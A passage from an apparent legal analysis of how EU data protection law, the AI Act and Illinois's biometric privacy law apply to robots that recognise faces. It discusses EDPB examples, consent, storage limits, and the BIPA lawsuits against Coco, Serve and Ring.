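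Opt-in training works only if people know what they are agreeing to. The Roomba testers had opted in, but many didn't understand who would see the pictures, and other people in their homes may not have agreed. A delivery robot can't get consent from everyone on a pavement, so its operator would have to blur passers-by or hire people to walk in front of the robot. Volunteers may also be unrepresentative. If few of them use wheelchairs, for example, the robot may become less reliable at avoiding wheelchair users.

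Reducing recognition errors can justify keeping some data about enrolled users. When an operator installs a better neural network, the old templates no longer work, so the operator needs the enrolment photographs to compute new ones. An operator that has deleted the photographs must enrol everyone again. In a care home with 20 residents, this might take an afternoon, and staff could also ask each resident whether they still agree to face recognition.

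Operators can find out how often the robot misidentifies strangers without keeping the strangers' faces. If the robot suggests that a stranger is Ana and she corrects it, it can record the similarity score and the suggested name, then discard her template. If such mistakes become common, the operator can raise the match threshold.

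## What European law requires

Deleting a stranger's template right after a search reduces what a thief could steal, but it doesn't make the search lawful in the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers almost any use of information about identifiable people. The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, classifies AI systems by the risk posed by their purpose. For a robot that greets hotel guests by name, the GDPR is the more immediate obstacle, because most of the AI Act's duties for face recognition don't start until December 2027.

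### When a picture of a face becomes biometric data

A recognisable picture of someone is personal data, but it isn't automatically biometric data. Under Article 4(14) of the GDPR, biometric data results from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allows or confirms their unique identification. Article 9 prohibits processing such data to identify someone uniquely unless one of its listed exceptions applies.

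The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. Its Guidelines 3/2019 on video devices draw three tests from these articles. The data must relate to a characteristic of the body or behaviour, it must come from specific technical processing, and the purpose must be to identify a particular person.

Ordinary video from a lobby robot meets only the first test. The robot can find Ana's face in the picture and turn towards her without processing biometric data covered by Article 9. Once its software computes a template to search the gallery, the data meets all three tests.

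According to the EDPB, a shop that stores face templates to recognise a returning visitor and keep showing her tailored advertisements is uniquely identifying her, even if it never learns who she is. The ROS package on PAL Robotics' robots saves strangers' templates under random IDs by default, so it would also fall under Article 9 of the GDPR.

Article 9 of the GDPR does not cover a shop display that only estimates age and gender and creates no templates to single anyone out. The same should hold for a robot that estimates whether it is talking to a child. The rest of the GDPR still applies to the pictures.

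### Why private operators usually need explicit consent

Any use of personal data needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. For ordinary video, operators mostly rely on their legitimate interests. The EDPB's *Video devices & data protection* (2026), a short summary of the guidelines, lists three conditions. The operator must have a real and lawful interest, it must have no less intrusive way to achieve its goal, and the interests of the people filmed must not override its own. A delivery robot that films the pavement to avoid hitting people can probably meet all three if it deletes the video promptly.

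Biometric identification also needs an exception under Article 9, and legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. Most of them don't suit a hotel. One covers data that people have manifestly made public, but the EDPB says that walking into a camera's range doesn't count as doing so. Others depend on specific laws, for example on public health or employment.

The exception for vital interests might occasionally help a care home. If a resident with dementia goes missing in winter, the home could argue that a robot has to search for her face to save her life. The EDPB accepts this argument only in theory and in exceptional cases. The home would have to show that the search was absolutely necessary and that she was incapable of consenting. It couldn't then use the same system for routine greetings.

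This leaves explicit consent, which the EDPB expects private operators to need in most cases from everyone their system scans, whether they use face recognition for marketing, statistics or even security. Consent under the GDPR has to be informed, specific and freely given, and the person must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. "Explicit" means that they have to express it, for example by pressing a clearly labelled button, so an operator can't infer it from behaviour such as smiling at the robot.

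An operator can't make its service depend on face recognition either. It has to offer an alternative without extra cost or restrictions. The alternative must also work for people the system can't enrol, for instance because of a disability. The QR code that Tonkin and colleagues offered visitors in Sydney is close to what the EDPB has in mind, except that it required a phone. The EDPB allows for rare cases in which biometric processing is itself the service. A museum could limit an exhibit that demonstrates face recognition to people who agree to it, but it could hardly do the same with a robot that guides visitors.

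### The EDPB's hotel example

In an example from Guidelines 3/2019 that could almost describe a lobby robot, a hotel's cameras use face recognition to alert the manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs gave explicit consent before the hotel added them to its database, but the EDPB considers the system unlawful unless all the other guests it scans have consented too. The EDPB's April 2026 summary repeats the example and adds that a hotel that can't get everyone's consent must not capture the other guests' biometric data.

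A robot that greets enrolled guests as they cross the lobby must also compute a stranger's face template before it can tell that she isn't enrolled. If 50 enrolled guests and 1,000 strangers pass the robot each day, the hotel needs consent from all 1,050 people but has it from only 50.

Deleting the strangers' templates quickly doesn't solve this. In another of the EDPB's examples, a shop uses face recognition to tailor advertisements to its customers. The system is unlawful if it captures passers-by who haven't consented, even if the shop deletes their templates as quickly as possible. On-device processing doesn't solve the problem either, because the GDPR applies to a template on a robot as much as to one on a server, but on-device processing does make the hotel's security duties easier to meet.

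The hotel might object that it doesn't want to identify strangers and uses a stranger's template only to check whether the person is Ana. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2019) made a related argument when the EDPB consulted on the guidelines, saying that the stricter rules should apply only to data that meets the GDPR's definition of biometric data.

The EDPB reasons that such a system exists to pick out individuals, so the operator needs an exception for everyone the camera captures. This seems the better reading, because the software compares the stranger's face with Ana's to find out whether the stranger is Ana, and a false match would identify the stranger as Ana. But the EDPB's guidelines don't bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree.

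The EDPB's other examples point to designs that would be lawful. At a building's door, the person starts the face recognition herself, for instance by pressing a button, and can use a badge or key instead. At an airport, the cameras sit in a gantry that only enrolled passengers walk through. A concert hall needs separate entrances, placed so the biometric one doesn't capture people heading for the other.

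A hotel could adapt these by standing its robot in an alcove and leaving recognition off until a guest presses a button. A distance limit like the Moratuwa receptionist's is not enough by itself, because someone who walks past at one metre hasn't consented. DEVI asks visitors for permission too late, only after its search has failed.

Unprompted greetings would then be lawful only where everyone in view has agreed. That might be possible in a members' club or a small care home whose staff ask every regular visitor, but almost certainly not in a hotel lobby.

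### Impact assessments and storage limits

If an operator's plans are likely to pose a high risk to people, it must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts. This is a written analysis of what the system does, whether it is necessary, what could go wrong and how the operator will reduce the risks. The EDPB lists large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area as one case that requires an assessment. A robot that scans a thousand people a day in a lobby would probably fit that description.

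In the assessment, the hotel would have to explain why a badge or a typed name wouldn't be enough. It should also record how often the software mistakes strangers for guests, and whether it does so more often for some groups. If the remaining risk is high, the hotel must consult the data protection authority before switching the system on.

The GDPR sets no fixed storage periods. Operators may keep personal data only for as long as their purpose requires, and the EDPB's guidance makes this more concrete:

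| Data | What the EDPB expects |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary security video | A few days are often enough, because damage usually comes to light within one or two |
| Templates made only for a comparison | Immediate and secure deletion once the system has a result |
| Enrolled templates | No storage beyond the purpose for which the person enrolled |
| The pictures behind the templates | Deletion, with checks that it worked |

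If Ana agreed to be recognised during her stay, the hotel should delete her template when she checks out. If she also agreed to be recognised on future visits, the hotel can keep the template, but it needs a way to notice when she has stopped coming. An operator that wanted to store ordinary video for 30 days, the limit in Knightscope's undated policy, would have to justify the extra weeks.

If the operator doesn't keep the enrolment pictures, everyone has to enrol again when it changes its neural network. The EDPB suggests that operators who need to keep pictures consider adding noise that prevents anyone from computing a template from them, but then the operator couldn't use the pictures to compute new templates after an upgrade.

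The EDPB also wants operators to encrypt templates and to store them in a different database from names. The plain-text gallery file that PAL's package writes wouldn't meet this standard unless the operator encrypted it.

### Who is responsible, the maker or the operator?

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. For a robot in a hotel lobby, the controller is normally the hotel. If the robot's maker stores the gallery on its own servers and follows the hotel's instructions, the maker is a processor and needs a contract that limits what it may do. If the maker also uses guests' pictures to train its own software, it becomes a controller for that purpose and needs its own legal basis.

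A maker that sells a robot which does all its processing on board, and has no access to the robot afterwards, may be neither a controller nor a processor. Its default settings still matter, because the hotel is responsible for what they do. A hotel that ran PAL's package unchanged would enroll strangers without their consent, and it would not be excused because the software came that way.

Families are mostly exempt from the GDPR, which doesn't apply to what people do for purely personal or household reasons. A family can therefore let its robot dog learn a visitor's face without breaching the regulation. The EDPB reads this exemption narrowly, and DIGITALEUROPE unsuccessfully asked for a broader reading. A home camera that constantly records the street or a neighbour's property falls under the GDPR, and a robot that patrolled the front garden could too. The exemption also doesn't cover companies.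 If the robot's maker keeps the visitor's picture in its cloud, the visitor has rights against the maker but not against her hosts.

The AI Act divides responsibility differently. The provider, usually the maker, has to design and test the system properly, and the deployer, here the hotel, has to use it properly. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns that a deployer that modifies or rebrands a high-risk system may take on the provider's duties. This could happen to a hotel chain that put its own name on a robot receptionist or added face recognition to a robot sold without it.

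### Remote biometric identification under the AI Act

The AI Act's main category for face recognition is remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) breaks the definition into three conditions. The system's purpose must be to identify people biometrically. It must do so without their active involvement, typically at a distance. It must also compare their biometric data with a reference database. A robot's gallery counts as a reference database, since the database may hold the data of only one person.

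The AI Act's definition of remote biometric identification excludes verification, which means confirming that someone is who they claim to be. According to the European Commission's *Recital 17* page, this is because verification is likely to affect people's rights much less than a system that may process the biometric data of large numbers of people without their involvement.

The Act also defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does, because the data doesn't have to allow unique identification. Faces, voices and gait count, but clothes don't, so a robot can follow a guest by her red scarf without using biometric data. If it recognises her walk from a stored profile, it is using biometric data and could fall into the same category as a robot that recognises her face.

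### The ban on live police searches

According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the EU's ban on face recognition in public covers only real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, and has applied since February 2025. It has exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and locating suspects in certain serious crimes.

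Police couldn't avoid the ban by putting the camera on a patrol robot. Waiting a few minutes before searching the video wouldn't work either, because the Act rules out evasion through minor delays. But the ban doesn't apply to a shopping centre that uses a robot to look for known shoplifters on its own behalf, because that isn't police work.

The AI Act's high-risk category covers a shopping centre's use of face recognition to identify suspected shoplifters. The category isn't limited to the police, live video or places open to the public. One of the Commission's examples is a system that identifies a suspected burglar from a camera on private property. High-risk systems are legal under the AI Act if the provider and deployer meet its requirements, but the GDPR may still forbid them. The shopping centre would struggle to get explicit consent from the suspects.

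Police may also ask for a robot's stored video, as the Los Angeles police did with Serve's. In the EU, running face recognition on that video later would be high-risk rather than banned. Under the draft guidelines, officers can, without special permission, compare an unknown thief's face with their records to find out who he might be. If they already have a suspect and want to trace his movements through the footage, they need authorisation from a judge or a similar authority, which they must request within 48 hours of starting. They may not search everyone in a robot's footage just to see whom they can identify.

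### Does a robot that greets guests count?

None of the examples in the draft's biometrics chapter involves a robot, so robot makers have to reason from other cases. Several of the examples also appear on the European Commission's *Biometrics* page. The analogies in the last column below are not part of the Commission's guidance.

| The Commission's example | Remote biometric identification? | A similar robot |
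| --- | --- | --- |
| Surveillance cameras on the walls of a metro station that identify people | Yes | A patrol robot that searches for every face it passes |
| A metro gate that people approach to have their faces checked | No | A receptionist that searches only when a guest presses a button |
| A corridor that recognises registered people as they walk into a concert | No | A robot at the entrance to a conference |
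| A stadium entrance that checks for banned fans | No | A robot doorman |
| A thermal camera that counts occupied train seats | No | A delivery robot that only detects people |

Most service robots belong in the last row, because detecting only that someone is present is outside the category. A robot that greets enrolled guests is harder to classify, because it has to scan everyone else to find them.

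The robot's maker could cite the corridor, where cameras photograph people from several angles and check them against a database of registered people, who can walk through without stopping. Security staff or automatic doors turn everyone else away. The system must therefore scan strangers too, yet the Commission doesn't count it as a remote system and treats the registered people as active participants. The maker could argue that if scanning strangers doesn't make the corridor a remote system, it shouldn't make the robot one either. The robot's guests have also registered, and the strangers it scans are affected less, because the only consequence for them is that the robot doesn't greet them.

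But the corridor is only for letting people into an event, so everyone who enters it, registered or not, is trying to get in. A stranger crossing a hotel lobby to reach the lift wants nothing from the robot, and an enrolled guest may not have noticed it. The Commission also states that telling people about a system doesn't make them active participants. They have to take part, for example by consciously presenting themselves to a sensor placed to encourage this, so a sign at the hotel entrance wouldn't be enough.

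A robot's face recognition can count as remote even if the robot moves around and comes close to people. Police body cameras do both, and the Commission considers them remote when officers use them for untargeted filming of a demonstration with hundreds of participants.

A robot that searches for every face in the lobby therefore looks more like the cameras on the metro wall than like the corridor, and its maker should probably treat it as high-risk. A robot that waits for a button press should be outside the category. The case of a guest who walks up to ask for directions falls in between. She has chosen to approach the robot, but only to talk, and she may not know that it is also searching for her face. The maker would have a better case that the robot is outside the category if it asked people who wanted to be recognised to stand on a marked spot and look into the camera.

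Remote identification can happen in homes as well as in hotels and shops. The Commission gives the example of a home door that recognises registered residents when they deliberately present themselves at the entrance, which is not remote. A household robot that checks the face of everyone in the living room could be different, because people don't deliberately present themselves to it. The family has few duties under the Act, but the robot's maker could have the full set.

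A maker may also be able to use Article 6(3), which exempts systems on the high-risk list that pose no significant risk because, for example, they perform only a narrow procedural task. The exemption is unavailable if the system profiles people, which includes automatically evaluating their preferences. A robot that only greets a guest by name therefore has a better claim to the exemption than one that recommends a restaurant based on the guest's previous stays. The maker would have to document its reasoning and, as the law firm Cooley points out, still register the system in an EU database.

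### What the high-risk label would mean for a greeting

The label matters because it brings duties that were written for much more serious decisions. The provider must have a risk management system, technical documentation, automatic logs and evidence of accuracy. The deployer must assign trained people to oversee the system.

Remote biometric identification also has a special rule in Article 14, which bars deployers from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is a sensible safeguard before security guards stop a suspected thief. But if a greeting counts as an action, two employees would have to confirm a guest's identity before the robot could say hello, which would take too long. A maker would be better off redesigning the robot so that guests take part in the identification.

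Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. A public hospital would therefore need an assessment for its robot, but a private hotel normally wouldn't. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

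A robot that meets the AI Act's requirements can still break the GDPR. Its classification under the AI Act determines how much paperwork a greeting robot needs, but it may scan strangers only if the GDPR allows it. The concert corridor, for example, is outside the AI Act's high-risk category, but in its concert example the EDPB requires a separate entrance for people who don't want their faces scanned. An organiser who sent everyone through the corridor would comply with the Commission's draft and still break the GDPR as the EDPB reads it.

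### Robots that read emotions

The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, and treats them as high-risk elsewhere. The rules cover inferring from a smile that someone is happy, but not just detecting the smile, which is almost the same distinction Bryant and Howard draw between their approaches. A program like the one on TIAGo Head that labels faces as happy, sad or angry would therefore normally be illegal in a classroom and high-risk in a hotel, where the operator would also have to avoid using it on staff. The rules apply even if the robot doesn't know who the person is. The Commission's examples of emotion recognition systems include call-centre software that detects anger in customers' voices and a watch that shows its wearer's mood only to the wearer. Companion robots that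 analyse only people's words are not covered, but those that also analyse voices or faces to work out how someone feels may be. Since August 2026, anyone who uses an emotion recognition system professionally has had to tell the people exposed to it.

### When the rules apply

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new date for biometrics and the other stand-alone uses as 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

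The delay reflects a shortage of technical standards. These would tell makers how to test accuracy or document risks, and a maker that follows them can presume that it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published. The shortage matters more for face recognition than for most other uses because, without the relevant standards, the provider of a biometric system has to bring in an outside body to assess its compliance instead of doing so itself.

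If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a robot model before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. Makers that update their robots' software every few weeks may find it hard to tell when a change becomes significant, but adding or replacing a face recognition network would probably count.

The Omnibus also moved machinery, which includes many robots, out of the part of the Act that applies its high-risk rules directly. The Commission will write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028. The change covers AI that keeps a machine safe, such as software that stops a robot before it hits someone. It doesn't exempt a robot's face recognition from the rules on biometrics.

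The guidelines were still a draft in early December 2026, as far as public announcements show. The Commission published the draft on 19 May. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended the consultation by a month to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, a target also given in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The final text could still add a robot example or drop the corridor. Even the final version won't be binding. The general part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

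### A proposed exception for verification

On 19 November 2025, the same day it proposed the AI Omnibus, the Commission proposed a separate Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR. It would add an exception to Article 9 for biometric verification, so that an operator could confirm someone's identity without relying on explicit consent if the means of verification stayed under that person's sole control.

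The EDPB welcomed this exception in its *Digital Omnibus* announcement of February 2026, although it and the European Data Protection Supervisor strongly opposed another part of the package, which would narrow the definition of personal data. The exception was then still a proposal that the European Parliament and the Council had to adopt. The AI Omnibus that became law in July didn't include it. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends three regulations, and the GDPR isn't one of them. Until the exception becomes law, a hotel has to plan for explicit consent.

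Even then, the exception might not cover a robot that searches a gallery. It applies only to verification, and a robot that greets guests unprompted has no claimed identity to verify. The gallery is also under the hotel's control, not the guests'. And the exception does not cover strangers, who have claimed no identity and hold no template.

A robot could be designed to fit it by storing the only copy of Ana's template on her phone. When she wanted the robot to recognise her, she would hold the phone to a reader, the robot would photograph the face in front of it, and the phone would compare the photo with her template and return a yes or no. The EDPB recommends this kind of storage in controlled settings, or a central database in which each template is encrypted with a key that only the guest holds.

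If the phone sent the template to the robot instead, a regulator might doubt that the template was still under her sole control, because the robot could keep a copy. The robot would also have to ignore the person standing behind her. Since she would have to take out her phone each time, she might as well show a code on its screen, unless the robot has to check that nobody has borrowed the phone.

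## What United States law requires, and the lawsuits over robots

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so the rules for how robots may use face data depend largely on the state. Illinois has the strictest rules, set out in its *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008). People can sue under BIPA without waiting for a regulator to act, and in October 2026 two customers used it to sue companies that run delivery robots.

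### What BIPA requires

BIPA covers two kinds of data. A "biometric identifier" is a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. "Biometric information" is information based on a biometric identifier and "used to identify an individual". Photographs and physical descriptions, such as height or hair colour, don't count as identifiers. If Ana stays at a hotel in Chicago, an ordinary picture of her in the lobby is not biometric data, but the template the robot uses to recognise her very probably is.

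Before a company collects either kind of data, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why and for how long, and get a written release, meaning informed written consent. Since August 2024, an electronic signature has been enough. BIPA's definition of an electronic signature includes sounds, so a recorded "yes" might count if the person meant it as a signature. The notice still has to be in writing, so a robot that enrols visitors through conversation, like DEVI, would have to show it on its screen first.

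The hotel has much the same problem with strangers in Illinois as in Europe, because the robot computes their templates before they have read or signed anything. Deleting the template a second later probably doesn't help, because BIPA covers capturing data as well as storing it.

A company that possesses biometric data must publish a policy with a retention schedule. It must destroy the data once the original purpose is over or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. So even if Ana agreed to be recognised on later visits, the hotel could keep her template for at most three years after her last stay. The GDPR has no such fixed limit.

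BIPA bars the company from selling biometric data or otherwise profiting from it, even if the person agrees. The company may disclose the data only if the person consents, if the disclosure completes a financial transaction the person asked for, or if another law or a valid warrant or subpoena requires it. A hotel would break this rule if it volunteered its gallery to the police, as a Serve employee in Los Angeles did with a robot's video. The company must also protect the data with reasonable care and at least as well as it protects other confidential information.

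BIPA doesn't apply to state or local government agencies, or to contractors working for them, so a company that ran a patrol robot for a city's police could be exempt. But BIPA has no exemption for households, and its definition of a "private entity" includes any individual, so an Illinois family whose robot learned a visitor's face might have to give the visitor written notice, whereas a European family usually wouldn't.

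BIPA also excludes information captured from a patient in a health care setting, so a clinic in Illinois could probably use a robot like the one in Bogotá to recognise its patients, but not their visitors. The exclusion has limits. Quarles' *Seventh Circuit Narrows BIPA Healthcare Exemption* describes a "virtual try-on" tool from Gunnar Optiks, a company that sells glasses for digital eye strain. The tool scanned customers' faces to show them wearing different frames. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, revived the lawsuit against the company on 10 July 2026, according to DiCello Levitt's *Seventh Circuit Revives Illinois Biometric Privacy Class Action Against Gunnar Optiks* (2026). The exclusion may therefore not cover a care home's robot that greets residents at lunch.

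### What a violation costs

Someone who wins a BIPA case can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are higher. The court can also award legal fees and order the company to change its practices.

People can sue under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) without having suffered any harm beyond the violation itself. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, a boy alleged that an amusement park had taken his thumbprint for a season pass without the required notice or consent, and the park replied that he had suffered no injury. According to the law firm Sidley, the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously ruled in January 2019 that violating the boy's rights under BIPA was enough for him to sue. The judges pointed out that other Illinois laws require "actual damage" but BIPA doesn't, and that nobody can replace biometric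 data after a leak. If a robot in a hotel lobby scans a stranger's face without the required notice or consent, she therefore doesn't have to show that anyone stole her face template or that the robot mistook her for a guest.

A later ruling made the potential damages enormous. In *Cothron v. White Castle*, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a new claim arises every time a company collects someone's biometric data without consent. PAL's default is to run identification on every frame. If each frame counted as a collection, a robot working at 30 frames per second would owe a stranger

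$$30\times \$1{,}000=\$30{,}000$$

for each second she was in view. The court acknowledged the risk of "annihilative liability" but left it to lawmakers to fix, according to Mondaq's *Seventh Circuit Reins In BIPA Exposure*.

Illinois amended its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method now commits one violation, for which that person can recover at most once. On 1 April 2026, the Seventh Circuit ruled in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that this limit also applies to lawsuits that were already pending when it became law, as reported in Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

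The cost now depends mainly on how many different people the robot scans. A robot that scanned 100,000 people in a year could cost its operator $100 million at the lower rate. Courts allow classes of that size. Amazon faces one of more than 100,000 people who used its virtual try-on tool, according to Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class* (2025).

Sharing the data can increase what a company owes. The 2024 limit on disclosures applies only to repeated disclosures to the same recipient, so a company that gave a person's data to three AI developers might owe that person for three disclosures as well as for the collection.

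Such sums encourage lawsuits, and Privacy World's *2025 Year in Review Biometric Privacy Litigation* (2025) counts at least 100 proposed class actions under BIPA that year.

### Why Sony keeps aibo out of Illinois

Sony responded to BIPA by barring the sale and use of its robot dog, aibo, in Illinois. Trusted Reviews quoted Sony as explaining that aibo analyses the faces of people it sees so that it can learn to behave differently around familiar people. Sony thought the resulting data "may constitute 'biometric information'" under the state's law.

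BIPA doesn't ban face recognition, and Sony made the decision itself, although Cowan attributes it to "authorities". But an owner can sign a release only for herself and perhaps her children. Faegre Drinker's *Biometric Data Privacy* points out that aibo would also store data about other people, and getting permission from everyone who meets the dog would be difficult if not impossible.

Sony (2024) still excluded Illinois, along with the city of Baltimore, when it launched a limited "Espresso" edition of aibo in the United States in February 2024. It is less certain that Sony still excludes Illinois in late 2026, but its original reason remains. The 2024 amendment limited damages and allowed electronic signatures, but it did not remove the need for a release from each person.

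Other companies, such as Google with its Nest cameras, sell their products in Illinois with face recognition switched off. A camera still works without the feature, but aibo would lose much of its appeal if it could not tell its owner from a stranger.

### The lawsuits against Coco and Serve

On 9 October 2026, two men filed proposed class actions in Cook County, which includes Chicago. Mitchell Breidinger had received a DoorDash order from a Coco Robotics robot in September 2025. Barry Schain had received three Uber Eats orders from robots run by Serve Robotics. Both say that nobody told them the robots were collecting their biometric data.

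The complaints mainly allege that when a customer unlocks the robot's compartment, cameras and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, capture three-dimensional measurements of the customer's face and hands. They also allege that the robots scan passersby on the pavement. According to Oberoi, in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies of collecting customers’ hands and face*, the complaints allege that Coco shares data with OpenAI for AI training and that Serve licenses video and LiDAR data to others who train their own models.

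Both companies deny breaking the law. Coco says it has "not collected biometric data in Chicago" and so could not have shared any. Serve says that its robots use cameras and sensors to navigate safely and that its systems "are not designed to identify individuals or create biometric profiles".

Serve's statement covers what it does with the data but doesn't address whether its sensors measure faces. If a court decides that the law covers face measurements even when they identify nobody, Serve will need another defence. Coco's denial is broader, but the company may be relying on a narrow definition of biometric data.

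Serve's privacy notice lists AI training among the uses of its robots' data. BIPA restricts that use only if the data is biometric, so the claims about training also depend on that question.

The coverage from October mentions no ruling in either case.

### Is measuring a face a "scan of face geometry"?

The customers' best argument is the wording of BIPA. The definition of biometric *information* includes the phrase "used to identify an individual", but the definition of a biometric *identifier* just lists a scan of face geometry alongside fingerprints and other items. Lawmakers could have required identification in both definitions but did so in only one. The customers can also argue that a face scan, like a fingerprint, is the same kind of data whether or not anyone has looked up whose it is.

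The companies can reply that something that can't identify anyone is not a biometric "identifier". Their best authority is *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Facebook had made a "face signature" of Zellmer from photographs his friends had uploaded. The judges concluded that face signatures cannot identify people and that BIPA therefore doesn't cover them.

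That conclusion depended on evidence about Facebook's software. Lewis Brisbois' *2024 BIPA Developments* summarises a declaration by a Facebook product manager, who described a face signature as an abstract string of numbers that revealed nothing about non-users and "cannot be reverse-engineered". The experiments on rebuilding faces from templates suggest that some systems' templates can be reverse-engineered, so a customer suing a robot company could call an expert to testify to this and might get a different result.

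Several judges in Illinois have also required some ability to identify people:

| Case | What the software did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Martell v. X Corp.* (2024) | Turned pictures into codes to check them for nudity | Dismissed, because the codes weren't shown to identify anyone |
| *G.T. v. Samsung*, in the trial court | Grouped photographs of the same unnamed face | Dismissed, partly because only the phone's owner could add names |
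| Northwestern University (2026) | Shared photographs taken at events | Dismissed, because the complaint didn't adequately allege biometric data |
| *Tibbs v. Arlo* | Mapped faces from a security camera's infrared and visible light | Allowed to continue |

The first three results come from Inside Privacy's *Illinois Federal Court Dismisses BIPA Suit Against X*, Lewis Brisbois' *Illinois Federal Judge Delivers Another Win For BIPA Defendants* and Bloomberg Law's *Northwestern University Defeats Biometric Suit Over Event Photos* (2026). The Arlo case is the most useful to the Chicago customers because it also concerned sensors that map a face. But as Biometric Update's *Scope and Contours of BIPA Biometric Identifiers and Information* explains, the plaintiffs could point to Arlo's patents, which described the scans as able to identify particular people. The judge also had to assume that the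 plaintiffs' account was true.

The virtual try-on cases seem to help the customers too, since those tools fit glasses or make-up to a face without needing to identify the person. But Gunnar Optiks didn't dispute that facial geometry was a biometric identifier, so the Seventh Circuit's ruling doesn't settle the point.

A compromise is to ask whether the company could identify people with the data, even if it chooses not to. Ferrero (2025) writes that lower courts have read *Zellmer* narrowly in this way, focusing on the company that collects the data. Bloomberg Law's *Ring Loses Bid to Dismiss Biometric Claims Over Doorbell Cameras* (2022) reports that in an earlier lawsuit over Ring's doorbells, a judge in Seattle refused to dismiss the claims of people who didn't own one because he couldn't yet tell whether Ring could identify people with the data.

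This test could hurt a delivery company that can link a scan to an order, and so to a customer's account. But it can't apply to every picture that somebody might analyse later. Face recognition software can turn almost any clear photograph into a template, so a test that broad would make BIPA's exclusion of photographs nearly meaningless.

How much detail the sensors record also matters. At a distance $d$, LiDAR pulses separated by a small angle $\varphi$, in radians, land about

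$$s=d\,\varphi$$

apart. Suppose the angle is 0.2 degrees, or about 0.0035 radians. A customer's face one metre away would get a point every 3.5 mm, or roughly 43 points across a width of 15 cm. A pedestrian five metres away would get about nine, which is enough for the robot to avoid her but hardly a useful measurement of her face. Many LiDAR sensors also leave wider gaps between the rows of points.

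The software may measure more than the laser does, because a face detector that marks the eyes, nose and mouth measures the geometry of a face, even if the robot uses the result only to decide where to look. On the customers' literal reading, a robot receptionist in Illinois might need a signed release before making eye contact. The EDPB's approach avoids this result because it depends on whether the purpose is to identify someone.

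If Coco and Serve use their sensors only to steer and compute no face templates, they have the stronger case under the federal rulings so far. But the customers are suing in state court, which doesn't have to follow federal courts' reading of an Illinois law. The Seventh Circuit has also left the question open, and only the Illinois Supreme Court can settle it. Before then, the customers may get to see what the robots' software computes, if the judge lets the cases reach discovery.

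*Zellmer* could also help a hotel whose robot does compute templates. A stranger in the lobby is in a similar position to Zellmer, because the software makes a template of her but has no record to match it to. The hotel could argue that her template can't identify her, though the EDPB would reject that argument. The argument would be much weaker if the robot kept the template and recognised her on her next visit. The Ninth Circuit also held that BIPA protects everyone whose biometric data a company holds, including people who have never used its service.

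### Ring's Familiar Faces and the people at the door

People who pass a robot have less information about it than its customers do, and the dispute over Ring's doorbells shows the problems they may face. With Familiar Faces, Ring's app can alert an owner that "Chris" is at the front door, rather than "a person". To do this, it has to check the faces of visitors and passers-by who have never agreed to face recognition.

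Charles Sigwalt, who lives in Virginia, sued Amazon and Ring in Seattle on 1 June 2026. He alleges in *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026) that the feature collected his face data when he visited friends and relatives. He wants to represent everyone in the United States whose face it has scanned.

Sigwalt isn't suing under BIPA, because he lives in Virginia and Ring doesn't offer Familiar Faces in Illinois. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature*, his claims include violations of Virginia's consumer protection, appropriation and computer crime laws, as well as intrusion upon seclusion, a general legal claim for invading someone's privacy. He argues in his complaint that Ring can comply with biometric laws when it wants to, because it withholds the feature from Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon.

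In September, Amazon and Ring asked the court to dismiss the case. They argue that the plaintiffs haven't shown that the system processed their own faces, and that the plaintiffs can't use broader state laws to create biometric rights that lawmakers never approved (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*).

The argument about proof puts passers-by in a difficult position, because usually only the company or the camera's owner can find out whom a device has scanned. In a complaint against Google over Nest cameras, eight plaintiffs say they "cannot identify which devices scanned them" and blame how Google built the system. SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026), a blog article on the cases, reports that a judge in California combined that lawsuit with two others in September, and that no court had yet found Google or Amazon liable.

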